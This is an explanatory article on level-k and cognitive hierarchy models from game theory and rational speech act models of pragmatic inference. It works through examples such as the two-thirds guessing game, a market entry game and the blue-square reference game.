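# Level-k and rational speech act models of recursive reasoning

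## What it means to reason about another person's reasoning

Recursive reasoning is reasoning about another agent who is also reasoning about someone else, possibly oneself. Two families of formal models describe how people do it. Level-k models come from economics and deal with games, where a player has to guess what the other players will do. Rational speech act (RSA) models come from psychology and linguistics and deal with conversation, where a listener has to work out what a speaker meant. Both families have the same basic structure, which two small examples can show.

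Everyone in a room writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Anna supposes that the others will write down more or less anything, so their average should be about 50 and she should write 33. Then she realizes that the others may have reasoned the same way. If they all write 33, she should write 22, and if they all write 22, she should write 15. (Her own number shifts the average slightly, but in a large group she can ignore this.) She has no obvious place to stop, and if she never stops, she ends up at 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people.

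A blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. A speaker who may use only one word wants a listener to pick out one of them, and says "blue". The word fits two objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have identified it by saying "circle", whereas no single word identifies the blue square, since "square" also fits the green one. So "blue" probably means the blue square. This inference depends on the green square, even though nobody has mentioned it. Without it, "square" and "circle" would each identify one object, and a listener who heard "blue" could only guess between the two. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, asked people to bet on which object the speaker meant in displays of this kind.

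### Start, response and depth

Anna and the listener both start their reasoning from behaviour that involves no thought about other minds. In a level-k model this is level 0, which modellers usually assume is a random choice among the available actions. In an RSA model it is the behaviour of the literal listener, L0, who hears "blue" and considers the two blue objects equally likely.

Each model also has a rule for responding to that behaviour. Level-k players choose the best response, which is the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. A level 1 player best responds to level 0, a level 2 player to level 1, and so on. In an RSA model, the reasoning alternates between speaker and listener. A pragmatic speaker (S1) chooses words by how well L0 would understand them, minus the effort of saying them, and a pragmatic listener (L1) infers what S1 meant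 from the words chosen. Economists also abbreviate level 0 and level 1 to "L0" and "L1", but these are unrelated to the RSA listeners.

A model of recursive reasoning also has to specify where the reasoning stops. Level-k models let this vary between people, so Anna may take one step and her neighbour two. The *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes a basic RSA model with three layers for everybody, although the mathematics allows more.

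The person at the starting point of the reasoning may be imaginary. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of the level-k literature, treats level 0 as something that exists in the minds of higher types. A level 1 player assumes the others are level 0, and a level 2 player assumes the others think this way. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) similarly describes the literal listener as a "dummy" that ties the calculation to what words mean, without claiming that such listeners exist. Nagel's zero-order player is more like a real person, who picks a number at random or picks one that stands out. Even an imaginary starting point matters a good deal, because every later step builds on it. If Anna had expected an average of 60, her first step would have taken her to 40 and her second to 27.

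A player does best by reasoning one step further than everyone else, so depth of reasoning is not a measure of cleverness. If everyone else stops at 33, the winning number is about 22. A player who reasons ten steps picks a number below 1 and does worse than those who took one step. A person may therefore stop early because they think the others won't reason far. Crawford and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason people stop where they do, more than any limit on what they can work out, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

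### Why equilibrium is a weak guide to a new game

In economics, a game is any situation in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. A strategy is a plan for playing the game, which in the guessing game is a number. Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome, and a rational player chooses the strategy that gives the highest utility on average, given her beliefs.

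The classic prediction for a game is its Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. In the guessing game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If the highest guess were above 0, two thirds of the average would be below it, and whoever made that guess could improve their chances by guessing lower.

Crawford and colleagues recommend reading equilibrium as a claim about beliefs. It assumes that players are rational and that each is correct about what the others will do. Experience can supply correct beliefs, and people who have played enough similar games do tend to settle into an equilibrium. At a first encounter, players would have to reach correct beliefs by reasoning alone. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) starts from the same doubt about equilibrium in games without precedents.

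Players can reason their way to equilibrium more easily in the guessing game than in many other games. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so no sensible player guesses higher. If everyone knows that, nobody should guess above 44, and then nobody above 30. Common knowledge of rationality is enough to bring the players down to 0, but only after infinitely many rounds of this reasoning, and each player has to trust the others to have followed every round. In many other games the same procedure eliminates no choices, and the players would also need to know one another's beliefs. Crawford and colleagues add that hiring consultants does not solve the problem, since each side must still know that the other will follow equilibrium logic.

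Level-k models still assume that players are rational, but not that their beliefs about each other are correct. When Anna chooses 33, she is making the best choice she can, given what she believes about the others. Her error, if it is one, is that she pictures them as simpler reasoners than herself. To picture them at all, she needs what psychologists call theory of mind, the capacity to see other people as having beliefs and aims of their own. Crawford and colleagues give the example of children, who have to learn to look both ways before they cross a one-way street because they expect too firmly that drivers will behave sensibly.

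### Why literal meaning is a weak guide to conversation

Equilibrium assumes that people have finished reasoning about one another, whereas a purely literal reading of a remark involves no such reasoning. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the problem its standard form in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his example, A asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B hasn't said that the friend is the sort of person who might end up in prison, but has probably conveyed it. Grice called this further content an implicature.

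Grice argued that conversation is a cooperative activity. Speakers normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point, and listeners count on them to do so. Under this Cooperative Principle, he listed more specific maxims: speakers should give as much information as the occasion needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. He saw these maxims as common sense about working together. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

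The sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies" is literally true even if Alex ate every one, but most listeners take it to mean that some are left. Degen sets out the usual account of why. The speaker could have said "all", which would have been relevant and more informative, and would have done so if they knew that Alex had finished the cookies. Since this speaker does know how many Alex ate, the listener can conclude that Alex did not eat them all.

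On that account the implicature either arises or it doesn't. RSA models make it a matter of degree by using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. The rule multiplies how likely each possibility was beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the listener with three objects, the evidence is the word "blue". A speaker who means the square is more likely to use that word, so the listener's belief shifts towards the square without ruling out the circle. If the circle were more eye-catching, the listener might lean back towards it. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank replace Grice's maxims with the speaker's utility, a single quantity that rises with what the listener learns and falls with the effort of speaking.

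### Where the two models come from

The economic line begins with John Maynard Keynes, who complained in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that professional investors use their skill to predict what the market will think of a share in a few months' time. It makes no sense to pay 25 for something one believes to be worth 30 if the market is going to value it at 20. He compared this to newspaper competitions in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors. Picking one's own favourites does not help, and picking the faces that most people honestly find prettiest helps little, because the other competitors are not choosing honestly either. At the "third degree", Keynes wrote, people try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the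 average opinion to be", and he believed that some go to the fourth, the fifth and beyond. Nagel noted that Keynes's contest cannot show an observer how many steps a player has taken, because it amounts to guessing the average itself, and a player who starts from 50 answers 50 at every step. In Nagel's game the target is two thirds of the average, so each step gives a different number. Nagel had met the game in a class where Roger Guesnerie used it as a demonstration. Around the same time, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson were studying depth of reasoning in other games in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994), and in *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995) they divided players into types by the model each holds of the others. Crawford and colleagues trace the level-k model to this work by Nagel and by Stahl and Wilson.

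In the study of language, recursion already appears in Grice, whose general pattern for working out an implicature includes the clause "he knows (and knows that I know that he knows)". In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis showed how expectations about expectations help people coordinate. He stressed that each person does this nested reasoning alone, by reproducing the other's reasoning, and he thought people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order. Lewis also introduced the signaling game, in which a sender who knows the state of the world chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses what to do. His example, retold in the NetLogo Models Library's *Signaling Game*, is the arrangement between Paul Revere and the custodian of a Boston church, in which one lantern in the steeple meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. The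 opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as both men used it. Frank and Goodman kept the sender and receiver but gave them words whose literal meanings both already know. Their listener uses Bayes' rule to infer what a speaker who tries to be informative means, which turns Grice's idea into numerical predictions that experimenters can compare with people's bets.

### Predicting choices and describing thought

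A model of this kind can correctly predict what people choose without correctly describing how they reason, because different reasoning often leads to the same choice. Suppose the target in the guessing game is instead half the average, and Anna writes 25. She may have expected an average of 50 and halved it, or she may have ruled out everything above 50, then everything above 25, and stopped. With a target of two thirds of the average, the two methods give different numbers. A player who starts from 50 gets 33, 22 and 15 in successive steps, while one who starts from 100 gets 67, 44 and 30. Nagel used this difference to tell the two starting points apart. This is harder in other games. Crawford and colleagues point out that in simple games, low-level players often choose exactly what equilibrium predicts, but through different reasoning.

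The speech act model raises the same difficulty. In the model, the speaker S1 imagines a literal listener and compares how well each word would identify the object to that listener. *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) shows that when all the words are equally easy to say, this calculation reduces to a rule that doesn't refer to a listener. The rule favours, among the words that are true of the object, those that fit fewer things in view. A speaker who followed it out of habit, without thinking about anyone's mind, would choose the same words with the same frequency, so no record of those choices could distinguish the two speakers.

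Researchers on language have mostly settled for the weaker claim. Grice required that a listener be able to work out an implicature by argument, but allowed that in practice the listener may grasp it by intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* observes that people handle implicatures all the time, mostly without being aware of it. For Goodman and Frank, "rational" in the model's name describes what listeners assume about speakers, and how rational speakers really are is "a separate question".

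Economists who favour level-k models tend to claim that the models do more than predict choices. Crawford and colleagues present them as models of thinking as well as of decisions. They object to equilibrium and some related models partly because the required reasoning is too hard for anyone to carry out. This objection applies only to models that are supposed to describe thought, since a model meant only to forecast the numbers people will write down can succeed even if nobody could do the calculation in their head.

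## How to compute level-k and cognitive hierarchy predictions

### The level-k recursion

To compute a level-k prediction, the modeller fixes what level 0 does and then works out the best responses one level at a time. Take a guessing game where the target is p times the average and the group is large enough for each player to ignore their own effect on it. Every step then multiplies the previous guess by p. If level 0 averages 50, a level k player guesses

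50 × p^k

With a target of two thirds of the average, this gives Anna's 33, 22 and 15 for levels 1 to 3, and 9.9 for level 4. With a target of one half, levels 1 to 4 guess 25, 12.5, 6.3 and 3.1.

To predict a room's average, the modeller also needs to know what share of people are at each level, which the recursion doesn't provide. If half are level 1 and half are level 2, the average will be 27.8 and the winning number about 18.5. Researchers usually estimate the shares from data, and most also allow for random error in people's choices.

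In some games, players at a given level have several best responses. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2023) handles these ties by letting a level k player hold any belief about which of the tied actions level k − 1 players will choose, so the prediction can be a set of actions.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

In the level-k recursion, a level 3 player believes that everybody else is level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead have each player believe in a mixture of all the lower types. They count steps of thinking, with step 0 players choosing at random. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

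f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

The parameter τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes k steps knows the relative sizes of the groups below her, but overlooks everyone who takes k steps or more. She therefore believes that the share of step h players, for any h below k, is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

Suppose τ is 1.5 and the target is again two thirds of the average. A step 1 player believes everyone else is at step 0, so she guesses 33.3, like a level 1 player. Step 1 players are 1.5 times as common as step 0 players, so a step 2 player puts a weight of 0.4 on step 0 and 0.6 on step 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7. A step 3 player puts weights of 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31 on steps 0, 1 and 2, expects an average of 35.9, and guesses 23.9.

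| Steps or level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The hierarchy guesses fall more slowly because every player above step 0 keeps some weight on step 0 players. That weight drops from 1 at step 1 to 0.4 at step 2 and 0.28 at step 3, but it can't drop below 0.22, the true share of step 0 players. As k rises, a player's beliefs approach the true mixture, whose average guess is about 33.5, and her own guess settles at two thirds of that, or 22.3. Further thinking then gains her nothing. A level-k player's beliefs, however, become less accurate at high levels. By level 5 she expects everyone to guess 9.9, although hardly anyone does.

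It is a little odd for a player to know exactly how many people think less than she does but never suspect that anyone thinks as much. Evans, Gibbs and McGough (2024) make this objection in *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast*, and find the assumption even harder to accept when people play repeatedly. Camerer and colleagues defend it with evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried a version of the model in which players recognize others at their own step, and it fit worse across five data sets.

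### Why a Poisson distribution, and what value of τ

Camerer and colleagues justify the Poisson form by arguing that each extra step of thinking takes more effort. A step k player must do all the lower types' calculations and then combine them, which puts more strain on working memory as k rises. The proportion of people who go on from one step to the next therefore plausibly keeps shrinking. If f(k)/f(k − 1) is proportional to 1/k, the distribution is Poisson. The choice of 1/k is mainly for convenience, but it loses little accuracy. In four of five data sets, letting the share at each step vary freely up to step 7 improved the log likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by less than 1 percent.

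They then estimated τ from 24 sets of guessing game data, choosing the value that best reproduced the average guess in each. The introduction to their paper gives the median estimate as 1.61, but the 24 values they list have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The values range from 0 to 4.9. The estimate was 1.0 for company chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. About half of the confidence intervals include 1.5.

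Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues conclude that values between 1 and 2 explain the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 as a default for a new one. That is a reasonable first guess, but the estimate for an individual game can be far from it. In three of Stahl and Wilson's games the estimate was 0, because many people chose the equilibrium strategy, which no number of thinking steps leads to.

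The Poisson form also requires 22 percent of players to be level 0, choosing at random, when τ is 1.5. Crawford and colleagues report that when researchers model errors separately, the estimated share of level 0 players is usually small or zero. They suspect that the level 0 share in a cognitive hierarchy model partly reflects mistakes by players at higher levels.

### A market entry game

Suppose a very large number of firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for a share d of them. Each entrant earns 1 if no more than that share enter, and 0 if more do. A firm that stays out earns 0.5 either way. In equilibrium, the share that enters is about d.

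Suppose the market has room for 30 percent of the players. Level 0 players choose at random, so a level 1 player expects half of the others to enter and stays out. A level 2 player expects everyone else to stay out, and enters. A level 3 player expects everyone else to enter, and stays out. Higher levels keep alternating in this way. If the market has room for 70 percent, the levels also alternate, but the odd levels enter and the even levels stay out. A level-k player's choice depends only on whether there is room for more or less than half of the players.

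Cognitive hierarchy players distinguish more finely between capacities. With τ at 1.5 and room for 30 percent of the population, step 1 players stay out as before. A step 2 player expects half of the step 0 players and none of the step 1 players to enter, for a total of 20 percent, so she enters. She would stay out if there were room for only 10 percent. With room for 30 percent, a step 3 player stays out because she expects 45 percent to enter, and all higher types stay out too. The entrants are half of the step 0 players and all of the step 2 players, or 36 percent of the population.

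| Room in the market | Entry, level-k | Entry, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 11% |
| 30% | 41% | 36% |
| 40% | 41% | 41% |
| 60% | 59% | 59% |
| 70% | 59% | 64% |
| 90% | 59% | 89% |

Both columns use the same Poisson shares, so they differ only in what players believe about each other. The level-k prediction jumps once, at one half, while the cognitive hierarchy prediction stays fairly close to the equilibrium throughout.

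The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran entry games of this kind and was surprised by how well people filled the market without communicating. "To a psychologist, it looks like magic," he wrote. In Camerer and colleagues' explanation, higher types act as though they were moving later, working out what the lower types will do and filling whatever room is left. The model also reproduces the experimental finding that slightly too many people enter small markets and slightly too few enter large ones. This happens in the model because half of the step 0 players enter regardless of the room available. If τ is at most about 1.25, predicted entry never falls as the market grows. At 1.5, it dips very slightly when there is room for about half the players.

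This does not rule out level-k for entry games. Crawford and colleagues point out that a level-k model with payoff-sensitive errors can also produce smoother entry, and they show that the alternation can help people coordinate. In their two-person example, a player who enters alone earns a, which is greater than 1, while the other earns 1, and both earn nothing if they make the same choice. Odd levels enter and even levels stay out. If a share v of the population has an odd level and nobody is level 0, two random players coordinate with probability 2v(1 − v), which is one half when v is one half. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player enters with probability a/(1 + a), and they coordinate with probability 2a/(1 + a)². When a is 3, that is 37.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for the evenly split level-k population, which does better because its odd and even levels make different choices.

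### Why one game ends up near equilibrium and another far from it

With the same value of τ, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts behavior very close to equilibrium in the entry game but an average of 33.5 in the guessing game, where the equilibrium is 0. The predictions differ because the two games call for different responses to other people's mistakes. In the guessing game, the best response to guesses that are too high is to guess higher too, so each type repeats part of the error of the types below it. In the entry game, the best response when too many others enter is to stay out, which cancels the error. Economists call choices strategic complements when a player wants to move in the same direction as the others, and strategic substitutes when she wants to move in the opposite direction.

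Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran compared the two cases in a pricing experiment that Camerer and colleagues reanalysed. Groups of four chose prices from 1 to 30, and the equilibrium price was 11 or 14 depending on a player's costs. When prices were substitutes, the median prices were 11 and 14, as the hierarchy model predicts with τ = 1.5. When prices were complements, the medians were 21 and 22.5, while the same model predicts 21 and 26. To get these predictions, Camerer and colleagues had to assume that players looked at money payoffs without correcting them for the price level, and that step 1 players treated the other three as if they would all choose the same price. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern more strongly than the precise figures.

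### Iterated deletion and k-rationalizability

An action is strictly dominated if some other action, or some random mix of actions, gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Iterated deletion removes the dominated actions, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. Bernheim (1984) developed a closely related idea in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*. He asked what a player could justify choosing if she knew only that everyone is rational and that everyone knows this. An action is 1-rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others. It is 2-rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief in which the others choose only 1-rationalizable actions, and so on for higher k. In two-person games, the k-rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive k rounds of deletion.

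In the large-group guessing game, k rounds leave every guess from 0 up to 100 × (2/3)^k, and a level k guess is always half of this upper limit. More generally, Schipper and Zhou prove that in every finite game a level k choice is k-rationalizable, whatever one assumes about level 0. A level 1 choice is a best response to some belief, so it is 1-rationalizable. A level 2 player believes that the others make level 1 choices, which 2-rationalizability permits, and the same argument applies to every higher level.

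They also prove a partial converse. If an action is rationalizable at every k, some assumption about level 0 makes it a level 1 choice. A modeller who picks level 0 after seeing the data can therefore explain any rationalizable action with a single step of reasoning. The model's predictions are more precise than rationalizability only if the modeller fixes level 0 in advance.

Cognitive hierarchy players can violate k-rationalizability. In the example with τ at 1.5, a step 4 player guesses 22.8, although four rounds of deletion rule out anything above 19.8. Her guess is a best response to her beliefs, but she believes about a quarter of the others choose at random, whereas k-rationalizability requires her to believe they are all rational.

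In many games, rationalizability rules out very little. Bernheim gives an example with four strategies for each player, where the only equilibrium is for both to play their second. Their first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because a player can support them with an endless loop of beliefs. I choose one strategy because I expect you to choose another, and I expect that because I think you expect me to choose something else, and so on until the chain returns to where it began. *On the Dominance Solvability of Cournot Games* (1995) reports a similar problem in markets where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With enough firms, every quantity from zero to what a monopolist would produce survives deletion. A level-k model avoids such loops because its chain of beliefs ends at level 0.

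*Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that cognitive hierarchy choices, like k-rationalizable ones, can be derived for players with unlimited powers of reasoning. In Liu's version, a player's level is just a label. Everyone is rational, and it is common knowledge that each player expects the others to have lower labels, in the Poisson proportions. The resulting choices are the same as in the original model, except in games with ties. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether a person stopped at two steps because she could go no further or because her beliefs about the others made further steps pointless.

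### When higher levels reach equilibrium

In the guessing game, level-k guesses approach the equilibrium of 0 as the level rises. Evans and colleagues use a more general equation, in which an outcome, such as a price, equals γ + β times the average forecast of it. A level k forecast is then γ + β times the level k − 1 forecast. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by β, so forecasts approach equilibrium when β is between −1 and 1. The guessing game has γ = 0 and β = 2/3, so the distance shrinks by a third each time.

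In a market for crops, β is negative, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price. If the price is 90 minus half the expected price, the equilibrium is 60, and a level 0 forecast of 80 leads to forecasts of 50, 65 and 57.5 for levels 1, 2 and 3. These alternate between below and above the equilibrium but get closer to it. If the price is 150 minus 1.5 times the expected price, the equilibrium is still 60, but a level 0 forecast of 70 leads to 45, 82.5 and 26.3, which get further from it. Evans and colleagues observed participants reasoning in this alternating way in a laboratory market, although some economists have doubted that people would.

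In some other games, the predicted choices cycle as the level rises. Schipper and Zhou analyse a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. From level 1 to level 4, the row player chooses up, down, down, up, and at level 5 the sequence starts again. They compare this cycle to a passage Oskar Morgenstern published in 1928, in which Sherlock Holmes gets off the train early because he expects Moriarty to be waiting in Dover. A cleverer Moriarty would foresee this, a cleverer Holmes would then stay on the train, and so on.

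When the guessing game has only two players, every player above step 0 should choose 0, because two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. The formula 50 × p^k does not apply, because a player's own number makes up half of the average. With τ at 1.5, the hierarchy model predicts that at least 78 percent of players will choose 0. Camerer and colleagues report that people do choose 0 more often with two players than with three, but much less often than the model predicts.

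If a game has several equilibria, the first step can determine which one the players reach. Suppose each player can take a safe payment of 0.4, or take a risk that pays 1 if everybody else takes it and nothing otherwise. With two players, a step 1 player expects a 50 percent chance that the other will take the risk, so she takes it too. With three players, she expects only a 25 percent chance that both others will take it, so she plays safe. All higher types make the same choice as step 1, because the more people a player expects to make that choice, the more reason she has to make it. Experiments also find that larger groups are more likely to end up playing safe.

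In a cognitive hierarchy model, raising k while holding τ fixed does not generally lead to equilibrium. The guesses that settle at 22.3 are an example. When τ is very large compared with k, a step k player believes that nearly everyone else is at step k − 1, and the model behaves like level-k. Camerer and colleagues show that the model then approaches any equilibrium that players can reach in a finite number of rounds of deleting actions that are never better than another action and at least sometimes worse. They add that it does not approach equilibrium in every game.

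Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, attribute the endless alternation to the assumption that no player thinks her opponent is as sophisticated as she is. In their example, two players each choose Hawk or Dove. Two Doves earn 30 each, two Hawks earn nothing, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 70 and the Dove 20. Level 1 chooses Hawk, level 2 Dove, level 3 Hawk, and so on. Levin and Zhang instead let a player believe that her opponent chooses at random with probability λ and otherwise reasons as she does. If λ is 1, she is a level 1 player, and if λ is 0, the model gives the Nash equilibrium. When λ is above two thirds, both players choose Hawk. Below that, one can choose Hawk and the other Dove, as in equilibrium.

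This approach requires the players' choices to be consistent with one another, which brings back some of the circular reasoning that level-k models were meant to avoid. But it gives a way to describe learning. In data from auctions for an object worth the same to every bidder, Levin and Zhang estimated a lower λ for experienced bidders than for beginners.

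## How to compute what a speaker says and a listener infers

A rational speech act model has six ingredients, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) set out in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*:

- the possible meanings, m, which in the example with the coloured shapes are the three objects on the table
- the available utterances, u
- a lexicon, Lex(u, m), which is 1 if u is literally true of m and 0 if it is false (some models allow values in between, for words that fit more or less well)
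- a prior, P(m), which is how likely the listener thinks each meaning is before the speaker says anything
- a cost, C(u), for the effort of producing each utterance
- the rationality parameter, α, which sets how strongly the speaker favours the more useful utterance

In a reference game, where a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener picks the one meant, the experimenter fixes the objects and usually the words. In other settings, the modeller has to decide what else the speaker could have said, and Scontras and colleagues report that there is no settled method for this. Frank and Goodman measured the prior by telling people that the speaker had used a word they didn't know and asking which object they thought she meant. Nobody has a comparable way to measure α, so researchers usually choose the value that best fits their data. Most published models use values between 0 and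 20.

### The three equations

The literal listener, the pragmatic speaker and the pragmatic listener each have one equation:

L0(m | u) ∝ Lex(u, m)

S1(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(m | u) − C(u)])

L1(m | u) ∝ S1(u | m) × P(m)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The modeller works out the right-hand side for every option, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

L0 rules out every meaning that would make the utterance false and treats the rest as equally likely. For each possible utterance, S1 considers how much probability L0 would give to the meaning she has in mind. The utterance's utility is the logarithm of that probability, minus a penalty for the effort of saying it. The negative of the logarithm measures how surprised L0 would be to learn what she meant, so S1 is trying to keep his surprise low without too much effort. She chooses by soft-max, so she picks utterances with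 higher utility more often but doesn't always pick the best one. L1 then uses Bayes' rule to infer her meaning from the words she chose.

For calculations by hand, it is easier to write the speaker's equation as

S1(u | m) ∝ L0(m | u)^α × e^(−α × C(u))

Scontras and colleagues match the parts of this product to Grice's maxims. The first factor is 0 if the utterance is false, which corresponds to his demand for truthfulness. If the utterance is true, the factor is larger the fewer meanings it fits, which corresponds to his demand for enough information. The second factor favours brevity. A higher α strengthens the preference for informative and cheap utterances, but the speaker avoids false ones at any α above 0, and Grice too gave truthfulness a special place. (Readers who want to program the model should watch the cost term. Scontras and colleagues print its factor as 1/log C(u), which doesn't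 follow from their own equation, and Goodman and Frank add the cost where they should subtract it.)

### The blue square, worked through

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the available words are "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The objects have equal prior probabilities, and there are no utterance costs. Given "blue", L0 assigns probability 0.50 to each blue object, and given "square", 0.50 to each square. "Green" and "circle" each fit only one object, so L0 assigns that object probability 1.

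When α is 1, S1 chooses each word in proportion to the probability L0 would give her object on hearing it. If she means the blue circle, "circle" scores 1 and "blue" scores 0.5, so she says "circle" two thirds of the time. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 0.5, so she uses each half the time.

| Object meant | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
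| Blue square | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Green square | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

L1 hears "blue" and reads down that column. The priors are equal, so he only has to rescale 0.50 and 0.33 to add up to 1, which gives 0.60 for the blue square and 0.40 for the blue circle.

With α at 4, the speaker who means the circle gives "blue" a weight of 0.5 to the fourth power, or 0.0625, against 1 for the other word, so she says "blue" only 6 percent of the time. She still says "blue" half the time when she means the square, because both words remain equally good. When L1 hears "blue", he now gives the square a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.059), or 0.89. For any α, this probability is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3). As α grows, it approaches 1, and the model increasingly resembles the iterated best response model, in which speakers and listeners always choose the best option.

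The result depends heavily on what else the speaker could have said. If the word "circle" were unavailable, she would have to say "blue" every time she meant the circle, and L1 (with α at 1) would give the square a probability of only 0.33.

The same arithmetic shows how a listener infers "not all" from "some". In Degen's version, Alex had four cookies, the speaker can say "all", "some" or "none", and every number eaten is equally likely beforehand. On hearing "some", L0 assigns a probability of 0.25 to Alex having eaten all four. A speaker who knew that Alex ate all four would say "all" 80 percent of the time, so L1 lowers that probability to 0.06. With n cookies and α at 1, the probability is 1/n for L0 and 1/n² for L1. The implicature should therefore be stronger with ten cookies than with three. Degen had not seen anyone test this prediction in detail.

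### Unequal priors and costly words

Suppose the blue circle is more eye-catching, so the listener starts with a probability of 0.50 on it and 0.25 on each square. When he hears "blue" with α at 1, he multiplies the probability that the speaker would say "blue" for each object by that object's prior, which gives 0.50 × 0.25 for the blue square and 0.33 × 0.50 for the circle. After normalizing, the circle gets 0.57 and the blue square 0.43, so the prior has reversed his answer. His reasoning about the speaker still lowers the circle's probability, since a literal reading with the same prior would give it 0.67. With α at 4, this reasoning outweighs the prior, and the blue square gets 0.81.

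In this calculation, L0 ignores the prior. Degen notes that modellers differ on this point, and the choice greatly affects the result here. If L0 also starts with 0.50 on the circle, "blue" becomes better at indicating the circle and worse at indicating the square. With α at 1, S1 then says "blue" 40 percent of the time for either object, so L1 learns nothing from her choice beyond the literal meaning, and the probability of the circle stays at 0.67.

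Costs can also cancel the inference. Suppose the priors are equal again and "circle" has a cost of 1, perhaps because the word is hard to say. With α at 1, the score of "circle" for the circle falls from 1 to 0.37, below the 0.5 for "blue". The speaker then says "blue" for the circle 58 percent of the time, and L1, on hearing "blue", gives the square a probability of only 0.46. The inference disappears at a cost of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the value of α, because α multiplies cost and informativeness alike.

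Whether α should multiply the cost is debatable. A speaker may avoid a word because it takes effort, or because it doesn't come to mind. Scontras and colleagues point out that a more rational speaker should care more about saving effort, but has no reason to prefer whatever word occurs to her first. They suggest representing differences in how easily words come to mind with a separate factor that α does not affect.

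### What further rounds do

To continue past L1, a modeller adds a second speaker, S2, who chooses words with L1 in mind instead of L0, then a second pragmatic listener who interprets S2, and so on. In the game with equal priors and no costs, the probability that "blue" means the blue square changes as follows:

| Pragmatic listener | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.895 |
| Second | 0.636 | 0.9998 |
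| Third | 0.652 | above 0.9999 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 1 |

With α at 4, the listener is nearly certain after the second round. With α at 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the listener's probability for the intended meaning never exceeds two thirds. More reasoning helps in both cases, and some researchers had conjectured that an extra round never lowers the speaker's expected utility. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) showed that this is false.

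### What the recursion optimises

They proved that the speaker and the listener in an RSA model take turns at maximising a single quantity:

G = H(U | M) + α × E[V]

E[V] is expected utility, the average of log L(m | u) − C(u) over meanings and utterances. When C(u) is 0 for every utterance, it measures expected communicative success. H(U | M), the entropy of the speaker's choices, measures how unpredictable her words are to someone who knows what she means. It is 0 if she always uses the same word for the same meaning, and largest if she picks words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret low entropy as effort, since a speaker has to be selective to use the right word. On this interpretation, α sets how much weight RSA speakers give to being understood relative to the effort of choosing carefully.

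The proof treats the two turns separately. If the listener's behaviour is fixed, the speaker who maximises G is the soft-max speaker of the RSA equation. If the speaker's behaviour is fixed, the listener who maximises G is the one who uses Bayes' rule. G therefore never falls from one turn to the next, and because it has an upper bound, its value converges. The listener's turn cannot lower expected utility, because entropy depends only on the speaker and the listener can raise G only by raising expected utility. The speaker's turn can lower expected utility if it raises entropy enough to compensate.

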